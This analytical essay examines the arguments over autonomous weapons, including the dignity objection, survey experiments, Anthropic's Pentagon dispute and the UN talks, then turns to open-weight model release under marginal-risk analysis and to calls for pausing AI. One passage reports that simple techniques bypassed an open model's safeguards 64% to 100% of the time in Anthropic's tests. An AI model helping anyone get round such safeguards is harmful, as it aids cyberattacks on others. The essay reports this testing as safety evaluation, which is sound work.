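The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot the driver of a car that fails to stop, because he could be killed if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it is clearer whether the driver is a threat. Supporters of this view add that robots could carry more kinds of sensors, process data faster and act without the fear or anger that clouds soldiers' judgement.

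Arkin's argument is about what engineers could achieve. Rosendorf and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing technology distinguished lawful from unlawful targets as well as people do, and mentioned cases in which the highly automated Patriot air-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Arkin's argument also assumes that armies would program their robots to wait before firing, but a general with few robots left might prefer them to shoot first.

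If Arkin turns out to be right, someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because they endanger civilians has a reason to change sides, because the same concern would then count against sending soldiers.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a different objection at the Human Rights Council in 2013. The philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow have developed versions of it, and two German political scientists, Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, defend it at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

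1. Human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object.
2. Killing in war respects that dignity only if a human being makes the decision, because only a human being understands what taking a life means.
3. An autonomous weapon matches data to a target profile and has no such understanding.
4. It therefore violates the dignity of anyone it kills, including a soldier whom the laws of war allow others to kill, and it does so even if it never makes a mistake.

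Asaro's version of the dignity argument is about the death itself. He writes that deaths are "meaningless and arbitrary" unless somebody makes a meaningful decision to use violence. Others stress that a soldier may look at the enemy and decide not to fire, and that nobody can plead with an algorithm.

Sparrow has also argued that because many people feel revulsion at these weapons, deploying them would show disrespect for the people who feel it. This version of the argument depends on public opinion, so if people stopped minding once the machines became accurate, deploying them would no longer be disrespectful in this way.

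Critics of the dignity argument include Dieter Birnbacher and Adam Saxton. Rosendorf and colleagues summarise the usual replies: dignity is too vague a concept, victims may not care whether a human or a machine kills them, human soldiers often fall short of the same standard, and reducing mistaken deaths would matter more than any indignity.

Rosert and Sauer answer that the laws of war already rely on vague concepts such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. That seems right, although a treaty would still have to specify which weapons the principle rules out.

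The comparison with human soldiers is harder for defenders of the dignity objection to answer, because an artillery crew firing at map coordinates does not consider the individuals it will kill either. The officer who chose the target knows what shells do to people, but an officer who launches an autonomous drone at a training camp also knows what it will do. Defenders who condemn the drone and excuse the shell have to explain how closely a human decision must be tied to each death.

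Rosert and Sauer answer the claim that the victim is equally dead whether a human or a machine does the killing by saying that a person has a right to be recognised as human even in death. They add that the difference matters even more for the society that does the killing, because it may lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier carries the burden of having killed. This second reason is a prediction about consequences, and researchers could look for signs of it in countries that already fight mainly with missiles and remote-controlled drones. If they found none, the argument from the victim's dignity would be unaffected. Rosert and Sauer have added a prediction to an objection that did not need one, as the illustrator did by complaining about both permission and income.

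Protecting dignity by banning autonomous weapons can lead to more mistaken deaths. Suppose that in 100 strikes human pilots would kill the wrong person 12 times and a machine would do so 4 times. Banning the machine would then result in eight more mistaken deaths. Someone who treats the ban as a side constraint would accept those deaths. But the eight people are likely to be civilians, while the ban mostly protects the dignity of fighters, so someone who holds the principle only up to a limit might allow the machine in this case.

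### Rosert and Sauer's advice

Campaigners persuaded states to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 largely by arguing that these weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. The campaign against autonomous weapons borrowed that argument.

Rosert and Sauer think the objection that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate is sound for now but could stop being so. A landmine will go off under whoever steps on it, whereas a drone may become able to tell a child from a soldier. Campaigners who object on this ground imply that discriminating weapons would be acceptable, and opponents of a ban already say so. These campaigners also imply that machines may kill soldiers freely, and they invite a compromise that permits the weapons wherever civilians are unlikely to be, such as on the high seas.

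They therefore advise campaigners to put human dignity first. In a second article, *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), they recommend asking for a legal duty to keep humans in control rather than for a ban. In effect, they want campaigners who object on deontic grounds to stop leading with a forecast.

Rosert and Sauer's advice is right about durability, since the dignity argument does not depend on error rates and so no error rate can refute it. But they also predict that the argument "will gain traction", because the public's reaction to these weapons is mostly visceral. That forecast about persuasion could be wrong even if the argument is correct.

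One precedent seems to give them partial support. In 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to blind people, a measure meant to protect soldiers, so a campaign can succeed without relying on harm to civilians. But campaigners against the lasers described injuries that everyone can imagine, such as exploding eyeballs and permanent blindness. The indignity of dying by algorithm is much harder to picture, and Rosert and Sauer themselves say that an effective message has to be simple, concrete and emotional. The case against the lasers also rested on what they do to their victims, so it gives little support to the idea that states will ban a weapon for a purely deontic reason.

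### What people chose when the machine was accurate

Rosendorf and colleagues ran their experiment online in June 2022 with 999 American adults. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. Its commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a nearby village and can send either a drone whose remote human pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone that picks the target itself. Participants said which drone they would prefer.

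The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups. The control group read nothing about error rates. Three groups read that, in past operations, the piloted drone had been as likely as the autonomous one to mistake civilians for insurgents, somewhat more likely, or much more likely. The fifth group read that the risks were equal and that officers would answer for unlawful deaths.

| What participants read about the piloted drone's risk | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
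|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Same as the autonomous drone's | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher | 1.2 (could be chance) | about 66% |

The last three percentages are approximate because they come from applying the published odds ratios to the control group's 7%. Odds are the share who chose something divided by the share who did not, so 7% means odds of 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Doubling those odds gives 0.15, or 13%. Multiplying 0.15 by a little over ten gives about 1.55, or 61%.

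Support for the machine rose by almost 50 percentage points when it was slightly more accurate instead of equally risky, so accuracy probably decided the question for almost half of the participants. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents put the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many people who choose the human pilot therefore seem to be trying to protect civilians.

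Accuracy was not people's only concern, though. About 87% of those who read that the risks were equal still wanted the human pilot. If they cared only about mistakes, they should have had no preference. Some may have doubted the figures. Others may hold a principle that decides their choice when the risks are equal but doesn't outweigh civilian lives. About a third chose the human pilot even when the human-piloted drone was much more likely to hit civilians. Anyone who objects to the machine regardless of the consequences should be in that third.

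Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they preferred.

A month later, the researchers studied dignity by asking 836 of the original participants whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People who agreed more strongly with these views were more likely to prefer the human pilot, but most of this link disappeared once the piloted drone was even modestly riskier for civilians.

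This supports only limited conclusions about principled objections in general, because the score mixes a view about terrorists with a view about machines. And in the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the drones in how they affect human dignity, yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to. One participant in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". That is close to what Heyns and Asaro mean, but few people seem to express it in terms of dignity, so campaigners could make the same objection without using that word.

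The choice also had only two options, so a person who thinks both strikes are wrong may pick the drone that kills fewer civilians and still want a treaty against autonomous weapons, perhaps because she fears an arms race. Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support the weapons if they become more accurate than human-operated ones. Their experiment supports this prediction for a commander's choice between two drones, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would oppose a treaty.

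### Disputes about the method

An earlier experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when they were more useful militarily than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter, another political scientist, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that such a design primes people to think about usefulness and disregard morality. In Carpenter's view, it shows when people will abandon a moral concern at an expert's invitation, not what they believed was right beforehand.

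Horowitz replied on the same blog, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that plain polls are also flawed, because a pacifist will reject autonomous weapons for being weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues' study avoids this problem by comparing two armed drones, but Carpenter's complaint still applies to it, because it gave most participants figures about errors and no argument about dignity.

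Rosendorf and colleagues cite surveys in which 66% of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, while 42% worried about technical malfunctions. People appear to give a moral reason more readily than a practical one, but then choose largely according to the error rate. People who moralized other uses of AI did the opposite and defended their opposition in practical terms. The pattern for weapons looks more like the survey on genetically modified food, in which many people who said they opposed it "no matter what" later turned out to care about safety.

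To address another concern, that Americans might approve of almost anything aimed at terrorists, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China for *Mind over Metal*. They varied the error risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, information about the risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese participants were more supportive overall.

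A strong moral conviction can be about outcomes. Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally opposed?* (2026) used two surveys of Americans to distinguish how strongly people moralize autonomous weapons from whether they care about what the weapons are or what they do. Moral conviction was common, but some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. Someone whose moral objection is to civilian deaths might therefore still accept an accurate weapon.

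*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the widest survey, conducted in January 2026 with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country. People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and that autonomous weapons are unethical, tended to reject that system but were not generally more hostile to military AI.

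This shows campaigners that the principle has a narrow target. It does not show that the principle is independent of error rates, because someone who thinks the weapons will kill many civilians would also call them unethical. The results also show that people who saw greater risks in AI generally were more likely to support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a strategic necessity. If so, campaigners who tell the public that AI is dangerous may not turn people against AI weapons.

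Rosendorf and colleagues think the best strategy is to combine the moral argument with the argument about accidents to reach more people. On the evidence, the dignity argument persuades too few people by itself, and the argument from error rates may not last. A campaign that uses both would benefit from saying early that each is a separate reason to oppose these weapons. Otherwise, its opponents will claim that the whole case has failed once a drone passes an accuracy test.

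### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI company Anthropic used one argument of each kind in a dispute with the American government. Its head, Dario Amodei, published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February 2026. The department and other national security agencies already used Anthropic's Claude models widely, but the company refused to allow two uses.

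Amodei rejected mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values". He explained that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which would also need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist. But he thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

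If a later model identified targets better than trained soldiers and the department put proper oversight in place, Amodei's stated reasons for refusing to supply autonomous weapons would no longer apply. But his objection to surveillance would be stronger, because a more reliable model would produce a more complete picture of each citizen.

The offer of joint research suggests that the argument about reliability was not a recast moral objection, since someone who thought it wrong for machines to kill would be unlikely to offer to help them do it better. But Amodei did not say how reliable the weapons would have to be, or who would test them. Without those details, the department could not know what evidence would satisfy the company, and outsiders cannot check whether the company keeps its word.

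Campaigners who oppose autonomous weapons on principle ended up on the same side as Anthropic that February, much as David votes with Ben. They should expect Anthropic to stop siding with them if the technology improves.

According to Amodei, the government would contract only with AI companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop the safeguards. The demand is mainly about who should decide, so data on error rates would not settle the disagreement. A general could agree that Claude is too unreliable to choose targets and still insist that the armed forces, not a supplier, make that judgement. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions but claimed the right to withhold a product.

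If Congress required a warrant for the records that agencies now buy, the surveillance Amodei described would largely stop being a "lawful use", which might narrow the dispute even if neither side changed its values.

### Ethical objections at the UN

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons under the laws of war. This gave legal arguments an advantage from the start. Rosert and Sauer point out that when a group of government experts drew up ten possible guiding principles in 2018, five concerned law and none mentioned human dignity.

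The expert group's draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" on the grounds that the weapons need it to comply with international law. Like the argument about civilians, that reason could stop applying if machines came to comply better without supervision. The draft gave some protection against this by requiring a human to assess the legal obligations. It also asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", which a government could accept without agreeing that machines should never decide to kill.

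Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked in January for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity among other risks. The loss of dignity would remain even if engineers reduced the bias. A ban limited to weapons that target people also fits the dignity argument best. It would forbid a drone that hunts soldiers but could allow one like the Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source.

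The proposal made little progress. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign's organisation, complained that states had still not addressed the ethical and legal problem of weapons that target people, although it thought the text on human control could become the basis of a treaty. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September. An analysis of the outcome on the international law blog EJIL: Talk! is titled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch said the report understated states' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

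Russia and the United States were among the governments that opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross warned the conference in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control. Later that week the states agreed to continue talks. Geo News' headline, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), makes this sound like progress, while Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026) reports that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts have two years to develop rules but the states left open whether those rules will be binding.

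This outcome is poor evidence about which argument works better. The convention traditionally decides by consensus, so a campaign that persuaded 127 of its 128 member states could still fail. Rosert and Sauer had recommended challenging that custom and lobbying for a majority vote, which would at least let campaigners learn how many governments each argument can win over.

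## Open-weight models: freedom, concentrated power and marginal risk

The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot delete those copies or see how people use them. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and offers the model only through a service, where it can screen requests and shut down accounts.

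The dispute over releasing weights is partly about freedom and power, but much of the public argument has been about how much a release would help criminals.

### What each side values

Many supporters of release start from the freedom to study, run and modify software. A school with its own copy of a model can adapt it without asking permission, and no company can later switch it off. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of a closed model alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for it, although such models increasingly affect what people read and how they communicate. Other people can make different decisions about how an open model should behave.

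Supporters also worry about concentrated power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

That argument comes in two versions. One supporter may expect the few companies with the best models to raise prices or censor their users, which is a consequence claim. Another may think that no company should have so much control over people, even if it uses that control well. A moderator can separate the two by asking whether a supporter would still object to a company that sold access cheaply and refused only requests that nearly everyone thinks it should refuse.

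Some of this control already exists. The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* describes two weeks in which the US government and Anthropic restricted what others could do with frontier models. Open weights remove only part of this control. Kapoor and colleagues think open weights are unlikely to reduce concentration among the suppliers of computing and specialised chips, so a school with free weights may still depend on one of those suppliers to run them.

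Opponents of release stress that it is irreversible. Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards and withdraw the model. That loss is a matter of fact, but how much a society should give up to keep the chance of correcting a mistake is a question of value. Supporters of release can also appeal to irreversibility, because a company or government that gained enough power through closed models might never have to give it up.

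Opponents can also object on behalf of people who had no say in a model's release. Suppose criminals use an open model to steal a hospital's records. The patients never agreed to the release and may gain nothing from it. Their objection, like Russell's complaint about the AI race, is about consent, and they could still make it if the criminals had other tools available.

### How marginal risk became the question

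Researchers used to draw opposite conclusions from similar findings about open models. Some found that the models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Others replied that the same information was already online. Kapoor and colleagues thought such disputes were so heated because each study covered a different part of the problem. They proposed that everyone estimate *marginal risk*, which is how much risk a technology adds given what people could already do without it.

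Focusing on marginal risk let supporters of open release set aside harms that people could cause anyway, and it gave opponents a way to show officials that a particular release was dangerous. But an estimate of marginal risk doesn't account for the freedom to modify software or for the patient's consent, so people who cared most about those things had to argue about risk instead if they wanted to take part.

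The framework has six steps. Suppose the worry is that a gang will use an open model to write fraudulent emails to hospital staff.

1. *Identify the threat.* Say who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. *Estimate the existing risk.* Find out how much of this fraud happens without open models.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Hospitals already have email filters, and fraud is a crime.
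4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* If the filters catch fraudulent emails whoever writes them, the model adds little.
5. *Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.* The hospital might use the same model to detect fraud.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The estimate might assume, for example, that later models will not be much more persuasive.

Kapoor and colleagues found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had left their analysis incomplete. When they applied the framework to two threats in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which users of open models were already producing in large numbers. Two people arguing about "open models" could therefore both have been right, each about a different threat, and the framework would have helped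 them notice.

Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which have an interest in openness, but the finding about images shows that the method can also support the case against release. The paper acknowledges that the method does not cover unforeseen risks or provide a way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. The method helps estimate the probability of harm used in the threshold rule, but it does not set the threshold.

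President Biden had meanwhile asked the Commerce Department for a report on open weights. NTIA, the department's telecommunications agency, published it in July 2024. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency used a "marginal risk analysis", which considers the risks specific to open weights rather than the risks of AI in general. The advocacy group Public Knowledge reported that NTIA had found too little evidence to justify restrictions. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. FedScoop noted that such action could eventually include restricting access to models.

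A lack of evidence supports this advice only if the people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. One reason to put that burden on developers instead is that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Monitoring may reveal a danger in time to restrict the next model, but no one can retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

### One release, four baselines

An estimate of marginal risk compares the release with another situation, called the *baseline*. In an invented example, a developer plans to release a useful model that would also help criminals break into hospital computers. After the release, criminals would succeed 100 times a year. An official thinks the benefits of the release justify at most 20 additional break-ins a year.

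| What criminals could otherwise use | Break-ins a year | Added by the release | Within the official's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet alone | 40 | 60 | no |
| The internet and existing open models | 95 | 5 | yes |
| The internet and closed models with working safeguards | 50 | 50 | no |
| The internet and closed models with weak safeguards | 98 | 2 | yes |

The same model, with the same 100 break-ins, looks safe in two rows and dangerous in the other two.

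The number of break-ins in each row and the strength of a closed model's safeguards are both empirical matters. Testers can measure the safeguards by trying to get around them. Researchers can also ask what will happen if the developer doesn't release its model. With existing open models as the baseline, if a rival would release an equally dangerous model six months later, the developer's release adds two or three break-ins in total instead of five every year.

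None of this evidence can show which row to use, because each row estimates something different. The existing-models row estimates the difference this one release will make, the internet row estimates the total effect of open models so far, and the working-safeguards row estimates how much harm a general rule of keeping models closed could prevent.

A developer who feels responsible only for the difference its own decision makes will care about the 5. A developer who thinks nobody should hand criminals such a tool will not be reassured that others already have. That developer resembles the company that refused to build a manipulative chatbot even though it expected its rivals to. A legislator writing a rule for every developer has good reason to look at the total.

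The baseline of existing open models also rises with each release. Suppose break-ins start at 40 and twelve developers in turn each release a model that adds five. Each release is well within the official's limit of 20, but together they add 60. The official could instead apply the limit to the total, which would mean turning away the fifth developer. Whether that is fair, when the fifth model adds no more danger than any of the first four, is another question of value.

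Hospital staff can also use the new model to find weaknesses in their own systems. If this prevents ten break-ins, the total after the release falls from 100 to 90, which is fewer than the 95 with existing open models but far more than the 40 with the internet alone. The claim that "openness improves security" is then true only when the baseline is existing open models.

### What tests of open models have found

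When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, it published a risk assessment, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers retrained the model, as a malicious user might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

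Testing a deliberately misused version was a sensible precaution, but the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. It shows that gpt-oss was less capable than a model OpenAI already considered tolerable. However, OpenAI controls access to o3, so criminals could not necessarily use it for the same purposes. A comparison with a closed model is strong evidence about marginal risk only if attackers can already use that model.

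The same problem affects estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general ability | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch figures come from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects findings from the research organisation Epoch AI. AISI had measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch used different tests and a later model, so its October figure does not show that the gap widened again. The measured lag depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers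 cannot see.

A short lag between closed and open-weight models seems reassuring to anyone who assumes that attackers can already use the best closed models. AISI instead treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards, a reading that holds if safeguards keep attackers away from the closed models.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then released them. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before.

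The following month, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious people can do, though it can also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model therefore adds capability even when the baseline is existing open models.

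These results make part of the 2024 analysis out of date. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The first assumption has partly held. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. But Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, which gives attackers an advantage at the point when defenders used to gain one. Kapoor and colleagues wrote down their assumptions, as their sixth step requires, so a reader in 2026 can see which parts of the verdict to reconsider.

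### Where governments stand

American policy on open models has been mixed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks. Officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration also threatened sanctions over *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Meanwhile, the Energy Department was running a programme to promote open models. People were still discussing a ban in November, when Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what one would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

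Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open-weight models for reasons that a person worried about misuse could accept. If the United States stopped releasing open models, other countries would use Chinese ones, which Hedlin expects to be more dangerous. He wants the government to pay American developers for safer open models. His argument assumes that China will keep releasing its models, so it would weaken if China restricted them.

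China might restrict open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance encouraging open source with "security and controllability". Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech, though many observers took his call to encourage open source as a settled policy.

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues reported just after negotiators agreed on it. The version adopted in 2024 does not extend that exemption to general-purpose models classed as posing systemic risk. Britain's AISI recognises both the benefits of open models and the permanent risk from dangerous ones. It suggests combining several safeguards, none of which guarantees safety.

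### What the companies say

Twenty-five organisations published a letter against prohibiting open weights on 24 July 2026, and more than 200 others soon joined them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models give customers control over their data and keep AI out of "the hands of a few providers". It adds that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety", because more people can find and fix a model's weaknesses.

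The signatories have added a prediction about safety to an argument about control, and GLM-5.3 puts pressure only on the prediction.

Anthropic did not sign, but its head replied three days later. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban" and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He proposed limiting chip sales to China and cracking down on large-scale distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reports that he also proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

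The two positions are closer than the publicity suggested. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei concedes that harmless open models are good for everyone. They differ most clearly about what should happen before anyone knows whether a model is harmful. Amodei wants developers to test first, while the signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms and warn against premature restrictions. Like NTIA, the signatories put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

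Both sides also worry about concentrated power. The signatories worry about a handful of AI companies holding it. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will use superior AI for permanent military dominance or repression, and he says that whether the models are open is irrelevant to that fear.

### Who moved, and why

Meta was once the most prominent corporate defender of open models. In a July 2024 essay, its head, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that they would be safer than closed ones and that releasing them did not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to models. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta still supported openness and was among the letter's original 25 signatories, but it had moved from defending release in general to defending it selectively.

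Zuckerberg explained the change with a forecast about future systems. He did not cite a failed safety test, and the results on GLM-5.3 came a year after he wrote, so they cannot be the reason. Meta was also spending heavily on more capable models by then, which gave it a commercial reason not to release the best ones. Both explanations fit what Meta did. A change of values is harder to support, since Zuckerberg had defended openness mainly by its consequences.

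OpenAI's record is mixed in a different way. It sells mostly closed models, and Davison (2026), in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*, mentions reports that OpenAI was lobbying for more restrictions. Yet Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that OpenAI joined the July letter within days. In August its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with near-state-of-the-art cyber skills. OpenAI may not have changed its mind, since a company can oppose a ban and still fear the strongest open models. Signing also required little of OpenAI, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

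The American government advised against restrictions in 2024, but in 2026 it considered forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models. Rivalry with China explains this proposal better than marginal risk or new evidence of misuse does. Amodei pointed out that criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would do nothing to stop attacks, although it would protect American AI companies from competition. A joint British and American evaluation had also found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

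Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and this estimate has held up fairly well. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but that model's strength was in general benchmarks. Epoch's estimate of the cyber gap, 6 to 7 months, is within his range, while AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is mostly below it. A smaller gap would probably not have changed his policy, since he favours testing any sufficiently capable model wherever it comes from.

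Seger's case shows why it is risky to infer from someone's words that they have changed their mind. Kapoor and colleagues cite her 2023 work as an example of the worry that open weights help malicious people. In her more recent remark about concentrated power, she identifies the best argument for openness, but a person can recognise that argument and still think some models are too dangerous to release.

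Companies on every side have commercial motives. Nvidia signed the letter and expects open models to increase demand for its chips. Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if distillation became harder, although Amodei also opposes a ban that would shield his company from cheap competitors. A position that goes against a company's interests is better evidence of sincerity than one that serves them, but it is weak evidence that the company's forecast is right.

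Developers could make their motives easier to judge by announcing, before they test a model, which result would lead them to keep its weights private. OpenAI came close to this with gpt-oss, because it had already defined the level of danger it used for comparison. If a company gets the result it named and releases the model anyway, outsiders will know that the forecast did not decide the matter.

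## Pausing AI development: risk, delay and consent

A pause would stop companies from building the next model, unlike keeping a model's weights private, which limits who can use it. The best-known request for one is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which Tegmark defended in his debate with Ball.

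### The two letters

The signatories of the 2023 letter warned of machine-written propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the loss of control over civilisation. They also objected to leaving such decisions to unelected technology leaders, an objection that would stand even if none of the dangers were real.

Companies have since trained far more powerful models, and people are still in charge of civilisation. A critic can cite this against the warnings, although they are hard to refute because the signatories phrased them as questions without dates. The outcome has no bearing on who should have decided whether to train those models.

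The signatories thought a pause was feasible because "society has hit pause on other technologies" that might have been catastrophic, such as human cloning. That is a precedent for restraint, but far more money depends on AI than ever depended on human cloning.

The 2023 pause could have ended after six months, but the ban proposed in the 2025 statement would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly wanted it. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement was "not a call for a temporary pause". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

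The safety condition requires scientists to agree on a forecast of what will happen when someone builds superintelligence. It also leaves a value judgement open, because nobody has said how small a risk counts as safe. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about one in 800. Scientists who accept that figure might still disagree about whether it is safe or an outrageous risk to take with everyone's life.

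The condition about public support is a claim about legitimacy. Polling can show whether the public supports superintelligence, but not that developers need the public's permission. The Future of Life Institute complained in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

Because the statement requires both scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe and public consent, the ban would stay in place if every scientist thought it was safe but the public still said no. A signatory who fears only extinction has no obvious reason to want that, nor does one who cares only about consent have an obvious reason to keep the ban if the public wants to take a risk that alarms scientists. A moderator could ask each of them whether the ban should stay if only one condition is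 met.

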